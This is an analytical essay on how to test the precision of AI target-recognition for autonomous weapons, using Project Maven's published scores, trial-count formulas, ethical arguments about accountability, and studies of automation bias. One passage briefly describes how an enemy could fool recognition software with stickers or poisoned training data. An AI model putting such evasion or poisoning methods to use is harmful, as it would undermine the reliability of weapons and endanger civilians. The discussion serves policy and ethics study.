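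Precision also gives every wrong strike the same weight, though the harm varies greatly. An attack on an abandoned truck wastes a missile, while the one at Minab killed children in a school. Testers can show this difference by listing which non-targets the software misidentifies as targets, and how often, so that a commander can see whether these are mostly wrecks or minibuses.

### How many trials would prove it

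Proving that a weapon gets at least 95 percent right takes a surprisingly modest number of trials, provided it never fails. If a weapon has a probability R of being right in each trial, the chance that it gets n trials right in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Testers want a weapon that falls short of the requirement to have little chance of passing. If they want confidence C, they set that chance at 1 − C and solve for n:

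n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. For 95 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 58.4, so the weapon needs 59 trials without a failure. For 99 percent reliability at the same confidence, it needs 299. The confidence level describes the test. At 95 percent confidence, a weapon that is right no more than 95 percent of the time has at most a one in twenty chance of passing.

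Because a single failure ends such a test, even a weapon that is right 99 percent of the time would get through all 59 trials only 55 percent of the time. Testers can allow one failure and keep the confidence at 95 percent if they run 93 trials. The same weapon would then pass the test 76 percent of the time.

Testers have to choose the test plan before they start. If a manufacturer could repeat the 59-trial test until its weapon passed, a weapon that is right only 95 percent of the time would have about a 22 percent chance of passing within five attempts. Anyone reading a claim of 95 percent precision should therefore ask how many earlier attempts failed.

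In a test of precision, each trial is an object that the software has labeled a target, and a failure is a wrong label. Testers who show the software 59 tanks and get 59 correct answers have measured its sensitivity, so they need a realistic mixture of objects to measure precision. If one in a hundred is a target, a weapon that only just meets the officer's standard will label about one object in a hundred a target, so the testers need about 5,900 objects to get 59 labels. They could also test specificity directly, but by the formula, showing the required 99.95 percent takes nearly 6,000 non-targets without one false alarm.

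Testers can find 6,000 vehicles in recorded video quite cheaply, but flying a drone past that many would cost far more. The trials also have to be independent, and 59 frames of the same truck, filmed from the same angle on the same morning, count as little more than one trial.

### Published scores for Project Maven and for people

No government has published a test of this kind for an autonomous strike weapon. The most detailed public figures for military target recognition come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and which now supplies labels to Maven Smart System. These figures are for software that helps analysts, and most were published without the number of objects or the share that were real targets.

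In its first trials in the Middle East, in December 2017, Maven's software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60 percent of the time, and about 80 percent a little over a week later, according to UAS Vision. It did worse with special operations troops in Somalia. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. During one raid, however, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. Analysts can use software that is wrong more than half the time if they check everything it flags, but the same error rate would be disastrous in a weapon that attacks by itself.

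The public figure closest to the officer's 95 percent comes from a 2021 test by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps' work on AI targeting, gave the results that October, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported them. The software alone reached 44 percent precision, and human analysts alone reached about 85 percent. When analysts used the software to decide where to look, they exceeded 95 percent and cut the job from more than five hours to about one. The analysts removed most of the software's false alarms, so the test does not support using the software without them.

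By 2024, the corps' analysts were identifying objects correctly about 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. That year Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps' deputy commander, gave Maven Smart System a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. His staff retested the software every 90 days, with analysts confirming or rejecting each label. He said it got better every time.

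Human performance is an unreliable standard of comparison. Maven's team struggled to show whether its algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no measure of how well people did, Manson told The Wire China. The team also thought the comparison unfair, since software can search far more territory than any analyst could. Experienced screeners easily beat the early software on small objects. They could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, Manson told Democracy Now!, though an object might cover as few as three pixels. Microsoft, one of the suppliers, found such distinctions too hard and reduced its categories to "people" and "vehicles". That makes a good score easier to get, but it means the software does not distinguish men, women and children, which the project had hoped it would do.

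Analysts also make mistakes that software might catch. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the Minab strike. But one case can't show whether analysts or software make fewer errors overall.

Newer scores are hard to find. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran, according to Newsmax. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, mentions "high accuracy" but gives no number. The software has probably improved a great deal since 2021, so the 44 percent score should not be treated as current. Manson said in 2026 that a newer algorithm could recognize a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy at sea still fell short of what anyone would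 want, partly because a drop of spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking.

Recognition scores also don't show whether strikes do less harm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. In the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia, Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the next two years it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026). Deaths per strike rose by about a third.

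Maven may have had little to do with this. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where looser rules applied. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures weaken the claim that the software obviously saved lives, but they do not show that it caused any deaths.

A strike that Shabibi describes points to a problem with precision scores. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Even if he was telling the truth, a tester would have marked the detection correct, because the object was a vehicle. A precision score for a strike weapon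 has to count lawful targets, which takes much more information than a camera image provides.

### Why a test result may not hold in combat

Recognition software learns from examples, so it tends to fail on things that look different from them. Maven's algorithms had learned mainly from drone video of the Middle East. In the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different, their accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine in 2022, the scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent because the software had trouble with snow and could not tell a working tank from one whose turret had been blown off. The scores recovered after the suppliers retrained the software on new images, but retraining took time, and delays are most dangerous in the first days of an invasion.

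Testers can't subtract a fixed amount from a system's accuracy to account for bad weather. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers added falling snow to drone images and tested software that looked for people in them. One neural network's accuracy fell from 73 to 58 percent, while a stronger network's fell only from 94 to 90.

The trial formula also assumes that the test cases fairly represent what the weapon will encounter, but an enemy will try to make sure they don't. Pfaff and colleagues mention that a small piece of tape on a stop sign made self-driving cars read it as a speed limit, and they warn that an enemy could tamper with training data so that software ignores a whole class of vehicle. Such tricks would mostly protect the enemy's equipment. Civilians would be in more danger if the enemy moved troops in school buses and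 the weapon's makers then trained it to treat school buses as suspicious. A weapon that passed 59 trials without a mistake could still fail every time against an enemy who had found a reliable trick.

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. In Homeland Security News Wire, Areej pointed out that certification establishes what a system can do under specified conditions at one moment, and means less if the system keeps learning. In the formula, each significant update resets the number of trials to zero, so a weapon that learned continuously in the field would never complete a test.

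Freezing the software is not safe either, since retraining rescued Maven in Ukraine. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the geospatial agency, complains that Pentagon approval processes freeze models while adversaries change their equipment and camouflage. Pierson also notes that targeting needs finer distinctions than ordinary analysis. An analyst may only need to know that something is a tank, but a strike may depend on whether it is a T-72 or a newer T-90. Finer categories need more labeled examples, and those go out of date sooner.

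Armies could test each new version of the software on a large standard set of recorded images before releasing it, which would be quick and fairly cheap. They would have to replace the images as the war changed and keep them secret from the developers, who might otherwise tune the software to pass.

### Predicting accuracy before a war

*Artificial Intelligence And War* (Kuntz 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, separates accuracy from robustness. An algorithm is accurate if it does a particular job correctly in a given battle on a given day. It is robust if it also works later in a similar but not identical situation. A commander who approves an autonomous weapon before a war needs to know how robust it is, but a test score mostly measures accuracy.

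Kuntz found no sign that the Pentagon had department-wide measures for either, though some programs had excellent ones. Businesses already measure how far incoming data has drifted from their software's training data, and the military could do the same. Recognition software trained on photographs of a forest in winter should at least alert its users when the leaves come out. Kuntz also expects software that combines shape, heat and metal content to hold up better than software that relies on images alone. But even software that recognizes Russian-made tanks perfectly is little use for telling the two sides apart when both drive them.

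The report recommends that several senior commanders and the Pentagon's AI office develop competing tools for a few years, after which the defense secretary would choose the best. Until such tools exist, Kuntz would keep AI out of networks that identify targets and fire on them. This is stricter than the officer's position, because it requires a reliable way to predict precision as well as the precision itself.

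Software could help by reporting a confidence level for each label. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for example, the labels it gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. A weapon with well-calibrated software could hold fire whenever its confidence was below 95 percent, and its attacks would then be at least 95 percent precise, whatever the base rate. But calibration can also become less accurate in unfamiliar conditions. Pfaff and colleagues want systems that detect when new data differs from their training data and lower their confidence, but testers would have to check that this works in conditions the developers had not foreseen.

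Testing a weapon's precision requires a right answer to compare its judgments with. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that reliability scores suit software that identifies vehicles, because someone can check the vehicle afterward and retrain the software if it was wrong. They are much less suited to predictions of what an enemy intends, because people may never agree on whether a prediction was right. War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile* describes a hypothetical drone that rates three approaching men 59 percent likely to be hostile. If soldiers then shoot them, nobody may ever learn what the men were going to do. A 95 percent standard therefore makes sense for a weapon that targets tanks, but little sense for one that judges whether people are hostile.

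### Weapons rules that contain numbers

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons but sets no minimum score. The 1996 mine protocol to the CCW, the UN treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons, does set numerical limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10 percent survive the first mechanism, the backup can fail in only one percent of those.

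In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that American forces use no cluster munitions after 2018 that left more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. Replacements were not ready in time, and in 2017 the Pentagon dropped the deadline. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells that it said had a dud rate of no more than 2.35 percent. Congress had barred exports of cluster munitions with a dud rate above 1 percent, so President Biden used a waiver.

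A dud rate is much easier to test than precision, partly because testers don't need to know how many civilians live nearby. By the formula, 299 bomblets without a dud would support the 1 percent claim, and four artillery shells can hold that many, although bomblets from the same shell are not fully independent. But test results have been misleading. Makers and armies said the Israeli M85 bomblet, which has a self-destruct device, failed about 1 percent of the time or less. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, deminers found a rate closer to 10 percent. Partly for this reason, the states that banned most cluster munitions in 2008 defined the exceptions by design features, such as the number and weight of the bomblets, and not by a failure rate.

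A limit on false targets would be harder to write than any of these, because the same weapon can pass in one place and fail in another. A rule that required only "95 percent precision" would let the manufacturer choose a test range full of tanks. A better rule would limit the false alarms per 10,000 civilian vehicles, name the terrain, weather and countermeasures in which the limit applies, and require a new test after each software change. Where one vehicle in a hundred is a target, the officer's 95 percent precision works out to about five false alarms per 10,000 civilian vehicles.

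## Whether precision can replace a responsible person

The war college officer's remark suggests that an autonomous weapon's precision would make up for having no human to hold accountable if a fair test showed that at least 95 percent of what it attacks is a target. Whether that is a fair exchange depends partly on facts, such as how often soldiers attack the wrong target, and partly on what an army owes the people it might kill by mistake.

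### The comparison with soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case that machines could spare civilians better than people do. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) cites a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and Marines serving in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked noncombatants or damaged Iraqi property. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Only 55 percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the Marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

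Arkin expected robots to do better for several reasons. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when its identification of a target is uncertain. It has no anger or fear to cloud its decisions, it may have better sensors than a person, and it can combine more information faster. It could also report violations by the soldiers around it. And it need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", people's tendency under stress to bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin's example was the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Members of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending toward them when the ship's instruments showed it climbing.

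These reasons apply much better to some mistakes than to others. A robot at a checkpoint can wait to find out whether an approaching driver is a bomber, while a frightened soldier might shoot. But the sailors who fired at Minab were not in that kind of danger, and a robot given the same coordinates would have hit the same school. The survey measured mistreatment and attitudes but not how often soldiers attack the wrong target, which is the figure needed to compare them with a weapon.

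Arkin regarded precision as a good reason to use a weapon, but never as a substitute for a responsible person. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he thought that there might be a moral imperative to use robots if they obeyed the law of war better than soldiers. But he also wrote that a human must always ultimately bear responsibility for their use, and he supported a moratorium until the robots met international standards. Arkin (2015) wanted to limit them to specialized missions, such as guarding a perimeter, and to intense wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians. They would work alongside soldiers, who could override them.

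### Treating a weapon like a bridge

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) responded to Sparrow's argument that armies may not use a weapon if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. They argued that it can be permissible for some wrongful deaths to be nobody's fault.

Simpson and Müller began by arguing that a nearly autonomous machine does not excuse the people who use it. It is negligent to give a dangerous job to someone incompetent to do it. An adult who hands a learner the car keys and stays at home is responsible if the learner crashes, and Simpson and Müller thought the same of commanders who arm children or launch a robot that is not good enough for its task. So a gap in blame can arise only when the machine is good enough for the job and still makes a mistake.

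To explain that gap, Simpson and Müller compared weapons with bridges. Someone has to decide what loads, temperatures and earthquakes a bridge must withstand, weighing the cost of a stronger bridge against the harm a collapse would do. They called the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level". If a 7-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for 5 tons, the driver is responsible. If the bridge falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have been better spent elsewhere.

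A weapon that makes occasional mistakes is more like a medicine. Suppose regulators decide that no more than one in 1,000 patients should hallucinate after taking mefloquine, a malaria drug. Checking whether the drug meets that standard requires counting cases across many patients, because a single case is not enough to tell. The company is still responsible for the harm, because it knowingly sells a drug with this side effect, and it may owe compensation. But if the drug is worth having and stays within the limit, the company is not to blame.

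For weapons, the scheme divides the work among three groups. Governments set the permitted error rate and license a weapon only after thorough testing. Engineers build it to that standard, and commanders use it only in the conditions the license covers. If the weapon wrongly attacks people more often than the limit allows, investigators can ask whether the engineers built it badly, the commander used it outside the licensed conditions, or the government failed to regulate it. A government that set too lax a limit would also take on blame that might otherwise fall on engineers who followed the rules.

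If the weapon stays within the limit, nobody is to blame for its mistakes. Simpson and Müller's example is a limit of one noncombatant attacked for every 100 combatants. They agree that the noncombatant has a right not to be attacked, but compare the case to diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, which may be permissible even though it overrides the one worker's right.

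An obvious objection is that an army using these weapons moves risk from its own soldiers to foreign civilians, who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller answered with an example in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy would reduce expected deaths to 11, but only by making the risk five times higher for a million of those people, which most of us would find unfair. Another would reduce expected deaths to 10 by removing the risk for half the population and halving it for the rest, so everyone would be safer, though not equally.

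Simpson and Müller thought autonomous weapons could be like the second policy if they met two conditions. The weapons must put civilians at less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as is technically feasible. Weapons that meet both conditions are like a dam above a village, which might burst but is still safer than the floods it prevents. Simpson and Müller summed up their position as "Regulate; don't ban", though they accepted that there might be other reasons against the weapons, such as making it easier to start wars.

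The comparison with bridges is weakest on who sets the limit. A bridge inspector usually works for the public that will drive over the bridge, but a government licensing a weapon would set the risk for people in another country, who cannot vote it out, and its own army would be the customer. Simpson and Müller wanted international organizations to hold badly governed states to account, but even a well-governed state has this conflict of interest. The scheme also does not exist yet, since Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum error rate.

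A limit on the rate of wrong strikes would also be hard to enforce, because a weapon that exactly met a 2 percent limit would still, by chance, make 26 or more wrong strikes in 1,000 about one time in nine. Even if the number of wrong strikes were clearly too high, no family could learn whether their relative's death was one that the limit permitted.

### What a low error rate leaves out

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, conceded to Arkin that robots might one day tell military from civilian targets more reliably than people can, as long as they hunted only ships, tanks or aircraft within a set area. But he denied that doing better than human soldiers was the right test. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters cannot defend himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow thought it reasonable to demand perfection where innocent lives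 are at stake.

He also rejected the idea that civilians could make the exchange fair by preferring the robots. They would be choosing between robots and badly trained young soldiers because a foreign army had brought the war to their homes, and picking the smaller threat would not mean they had consented to either.

Sparrow's point about perfection is persuasive for deliberate or negligent killing, the cases he discussed, but less so for honest mistakes. A careful crew that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher has neither targeted civilians nor been negligent, and it is not obvious why a machine's mistake should be held to a much higher standard than theirs.

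Sparrow's main argument uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that whatever we do to people intentionally, even in war, must treat them as persons. Sparrow thought that when a machine picks the target, nobody decides that this person should die, and that this is deeply disrespectful. The objection applies to enemy soldiers the weapon correctly identifies as much as to civilians it kills by mistake, so no level of precision could answer it. Having a general accept the blame in advance would not answer it either.

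Sparrow admitted that the argument is weaker if the robot is only a tool. The killer is then the officer who launches it, and an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away does not know who is there either. He thought the disrespect in that case depends on what people commonly take killing by robot to express. Most societies regard mutilating a corpse as an insult, although the dead feel nothing. Sparrow believed most people already see killing by robot as treating human beings like vermin, and he considered this enough to justify a treaty banning the weapons.

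But conventions can change, and Simpson and Müller expected this one to fade, as objections to artillery did. The survey evidence is unfavorable to Sparrow, since many Americans dropped their opposition once the weapons protected US soldiers and worked well. Those respondents were imagining their own side's weapons, though, and people who expected to be the targets might feel differently.

Other philosophers doubt that dignity can decide the matter. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Leonard Kahn argued that a weapon meets the basic standard of respect if it acts as a responsible combatant would. It must attack only when militarily necessary, never target noncombatants, and minimize incidental harm to them. On that view, high precision is a large part of what respect requires. Sharkey (2018) advised critics of the weapons not to rely on dignity alone, because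 the concept is ambiguous and other weapons violate it too.

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) based his objection on the law instead. Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argued that a human must consider every use of lethal force, and that "no measure of performance" would make a machine an acceptable replacement. The law of war requires attackers to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, and neither has a fixed value that a program could look up. Asaro thought the duty was to do the weighing, not just to reach a good answer. By the same reasoning, a defendant has a right to a judge who considers the case, even if software could predict most verdicts.

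Asaro proposes using better software to advise the crew. He also pointed out that remote control already keeps soldiers out of danger, and so removes much of the fear that worried Arkin, while leaving the decision to a person. The Army's 2021 test of Project Maven supports his proposal, because analysts using the software were right more often than either the analysts or the software alone. The proposal fails when the enemy jams the radio link. An army would then have to choose between letting the weapon decide and not attacking, and Asaro's principle requires it not to attack.

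Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, raised a different objection in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs in September 2026. She traced "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. The word therefore implies a relationship in which people answer to those their actions affect. She complained that most work on "responsible AI" deals with legal compliance, although not everything lawful is ethical.

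By that standard, an error rate measures a weapon's performance but leaves the victims with nobody to question. Sparrow made a similar point in the podcast by Lushenko and colleagues, saying that computers would never stand trial for war crimes or explain a soldier's death to a grieving relative. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly distinguishes accountability from traceability. A family might learn from a perfect log which version of the software killed their son, but the log would not oblige anyone to explain his death to them.

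This objection also applies to armed forces with human crews, which often fail to answer to their victims' families, as after Minab. Much of what armies do now therefore fails Schwarz's standard, so the standard alone is not a reason to prefer human crews as they actually behave.

### An officer who answered for his mistake

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, former Army Ranger Ray Ramos (2026) describes taking responsibility for a mistake during a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into the fight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported movement. He authorized them to fire. They hit other Rangers, wounding one with a gunshot and another with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

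It was clear without an inquiry who had made the decision, and a force loses that clarity when software picks the target. But the prospect of having to answer for the decision did not prevent the mistake. He says all the information he had supported the same conclusion, and he thinks an AI system that could flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. He would still not let such a system make the decision, and his reason has more to do with judgment than blame. In close combat, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he doubts that more data will teach software to tell the difference.

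This is one man's experience, and it concerns friendly fire rather than civilian deaths, but it helps show where soldiers might accept these weapons. Ramos allows that they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, and Arkin and Sparrow also expect machines to do best away from crowds. All three find a low error rate more credible there than in a city.

### Two percent or eight percent

Suppose an army can use either an autonomous weapon that hits the wrong target in 2 percent of its strikes, with nobody accountable for the errors, or a crew that does so in 8 percent and can be prosecuted. In 1,000 strikes, the weapon would hit about 20 wrong targets and the crew about 80. If each of these mistaken strikes killed three people, as the one in Zaporizhzhia did, the weapon would kill about 60 people by mistake and the crew about 240. Only the weapon would meet the war college officer's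 standard, but the officer did not set that standard for weapons with an accountable human.

Using a crew so that someone can be held accountable would therefore lead to about 180 more deaths. Investigators could question the crew about each wrong strike, but probably very few people, if any, would be punished. Even the Kunduz hospital attack led to no criminal charges. The Navy disciplined nobody for the Vincennes attack and later gave the ship's captain a medal. The United States paid compensation to the victims' families in 1996, but a government can do that even when there is no crew to put on trial.

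Some people would count the absence of a crew as a benefit in itself. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues in part that young soldiers now carry much of the moral burden of their country's wars, and that reliable weapons could relieve them of it.

| | Which they would choose | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arkin | The weapon, for narrow missions, if a human is responsible for its use | Evidence that it does no better than soldiers in combat |
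| Simpson and Müller | The weapon, if 2 percent is the best engineers can do | A feasible weapon that errs less, or greater overall risk to civilians |
| Sparrow | Neither error rate is an excuse, and a treaty should ban the weapon | Lasting public acceptance of killing by robot |
| Asaro | The crew, with the software advising it | Nothing about the error rate |
| Schwarz | Probably the crew, since only people can answer to those they harm | Possibly evidence that the weapon would lead to less violence |
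| Ramos | The crew in close combat, and perhaps the weapon at sea or in the air | A setting with few civilians and little clutter |

Arkin, and Simpson and Müller, are the most likely to support the weapon, but none of them would accept the case exactly as stated. Arkin wants a responsible human. Simpson and Müller would excuse the permitted mistakes but want regulators, engineers and commanders to answer for any others. So the literature offers less support than one might expect for a weapon with nobody answerable, even a very precise one.

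The number of strikes matters as much as the error rate. If the weapon is so cheap and quick that the army attacks four times as many targets, it will hit 80 wrong targets, as many as the crew would have, and its advantage disappears. Sparrow made this point in the podcast about drones, which look good compared with saturation bombing but less so if the alternative was not to attack a target near civilians. In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz (2025) warned of an era of large-scale violence "at machine-speed", and in *Crimes of Dispassion*, she and Neil Renic argued that killing without emotion may lead to more violence, not less. Nobody yet knows how much autonomous weapons would increase the number of strikes, but that increase is the fact most likely to reverse the result.

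Error rates can also change over time. If the weapon's 2 percent error rate rose by half every year because nobody had to explain its mistakes, it would pass the crew's 8 percent in the fourth year, or sooner if the crew learned from its inquiries. This is the best practical argument for accountability. However, researchers have not shown that inquiries reduce wrong strikes, and the survey answers about not reporting comrades suggest that many inquiries never begin.

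The remaining disagreement is about values. Someone who would give up having a responsible person if that saved enough lives might choose a weapon with a 2 percent rate of wrong strikes over a crew with an 8 percent rate. The same person might keep the crew if the weapon's rate were 7 percent, since the weapon would then prevent only 10 wrong strikes in 1,000. The officer who wanted precision above 95 percent seems to have reasoned this way. Sparrow and Asaro do not, because they think some moral requirements for killing should not be traded for fewer wrong strikes.

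An army could also try to avoid the choice by making someone answerable for the more precise weapon. A senior officer could accept responsibility in advance, as Champagne and Tonkens proposed. Or a government could make itself legally liable for every wrong strike, including those that were nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller noted that such a strict rule might save many lives by giving the people in charge a reason to prevent mistakes. With either arrangement, the army would keep the 2 percent error rate and the victims' families would have someone to confront. That person could tell them why the army had used the weapon, but perhaps not why the weapon had targeted their relative.

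## Whether a human approver restores accountability

Armies usually propose to close the accountability gap by having a human approve each attack, so that investigators have someone to question about the choice of target. But the approver may have had only a few seconds to decide and only a software label to go on, and could truthfully tell an inquiry that the software had nearly always been right before. Such an approver may have had little power to change the outcome.

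### Taking the blame without the control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone protects the passengers by collapsing in a crash, and Elish argued that the operator can protect the system and its makers in a similar way. One of her examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Elish thought that discussion of the pilots' errors paid too little attention to how automation had left them unprepared.

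Military inquiries into civilian deaths often blame "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", whom war has left unable to make sound decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whose army puts them in a position where layers of software nudge or push them to agree with a targeting algorithm. She expects society to punish these operators after an incident, while the people who create, deploy and maintain the system face little accountability. Survey experiments on blame support her only in part, because in some of them Americans blamed the operator less as the machine became more autonomous.

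In Devitt's account, poorly informed people are not morally to blame unless they kept themselves from finding out. An approver who was shown a false label and could not check it would therefore be excused, but not one who could have checked it and didn't. So an approver's blame depends heavily on what they can see for themselves, how long they have to decide, and whether they can refuse.

### A formula for the approver's share

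Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to put a number on the approver's influence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, separate role responsibility, the duties a person must answer for, from causal responsibility, the person's actual effect on what happens. Their model measures the second. For a weapon whose software labels each object and whose operator has the final word, the formula is:

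human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the outcome, attack or no attack, and Y is the software's label. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain event. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the label is known, and it must come from the human. An approver who always follows the label therefore has a share of zero, and one whose decisions are unrelated to the label has a share of 100 percent.

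Suppose that half the objects are targets, that a wrong attack and a missed target count as equally bad, and that the approver alone would be right 84 percent of the time, about as often as the Army's analysts were in the Maven tests. The approver also has a separate view of each object, knows how good the software is, and combines the two sources perfectly. The model then gives these results:

| Software alone is right | Approver departs from its label | Approver's share |
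|---|---|---|
| 69 percent of the time | 279 times in 1,000 | 85 percent |
| 84 percent | 118 times in 1,000 | 52 percent |
| 95 percent | 22 times in 1,000 | 15 percent |
| 99 percent | once or twice in 1,000 | 2 percent |

In the third row, the approver attacks half the objects, so H(Z) is 1. The approver departs from the label with probability .022, so H(Z | Y) is −.022 log₂ .022 − .978 log₂ .978, or about .15. Because half the objects are targets, this software is also 95 percent precise. So software that met the war college officer's standard would leave a competent approver with about a seventh of the influence over the outcome.

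The approver still reduces total errors from 50 to 40, because about 16 of the 22 departures correct a mistake by the software and 6 introduce a new one. But the software labels 25 non-targets as targets, and the approver stops only 8 of those attacks. Even after doing everything right, the approver consents to the other 17, and an inquiry into any of them would find that he or she had good reason to.

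Douer and Meyer worked through a case in which a fifth of the objects were targets. The human share fell below 20 percent once the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from non-targets, and was close to zero once it was three times as good. They concluded that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They see a choice, as machines improve, between removing the human, limiting the automation, and keeping people whose presence satisfies the rules but has little effect on the results. They warn that in the last case the human may face unjustified legal liability and self-blame.

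The approver's share is larger if the approver and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. With a machine three times as good as the human, the share was under 10 percent when both set a similar threshold for attacking, but rose to 40 or 50 percent when the thresholds differed more than tenfold. So an approver who worries far more about killing civilians than the designers did can keep some real influence even over a superior machine, but the army would have to tolerate more missed targets.

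The model assigns the same share of responsibility to an operator who must approve an attack and one who can only stop it, because both make the final decision. That result depends on ignoring time, which matters when an attack is over in seconds. The model also assumes a rational approver who fully knows the machine's abilities, so its figures apply to people performing at their best.

The approver's share is also an average over many decisions, so it can't settle who is to blame for any one of them. If the software and the approver were both perfect, they would always agree, and that share would be zero even though the approver could have done the whole job alone. A low share therefore doesn't excuse an approver who sees a playground on the screen and approves the strike anyway.

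### How often people follow wrong advice

Deferring to better software is sensible, but it becomes automation bias when people accept the output without adequate checking and miss a mistake they could have found. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for this bias in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using data from a survey Horowitz and Kahn ran in nine countries in 2022.

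Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. A teammate then usually offered an identification, which the person could accept or ignore. The researchers randomly varied whether this teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. The study did not use a chatbot, although Defense One's article about it mentioned one.

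Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9 percent. These percentages seem to cover every easier trial with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets. By that estimate, these future officers accepted about one in twelve wrong recommendations when they could have seen the error.

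The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when it had been tested extensively and 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. Among the young public sample, this information made almost no difference.

Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues concluded that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The figure is doubtful because, if the advice was right in only half the trials, people would have had to reject it about nine times in ten when it was correct. The count probably includes people who already had the right answer and kept it.

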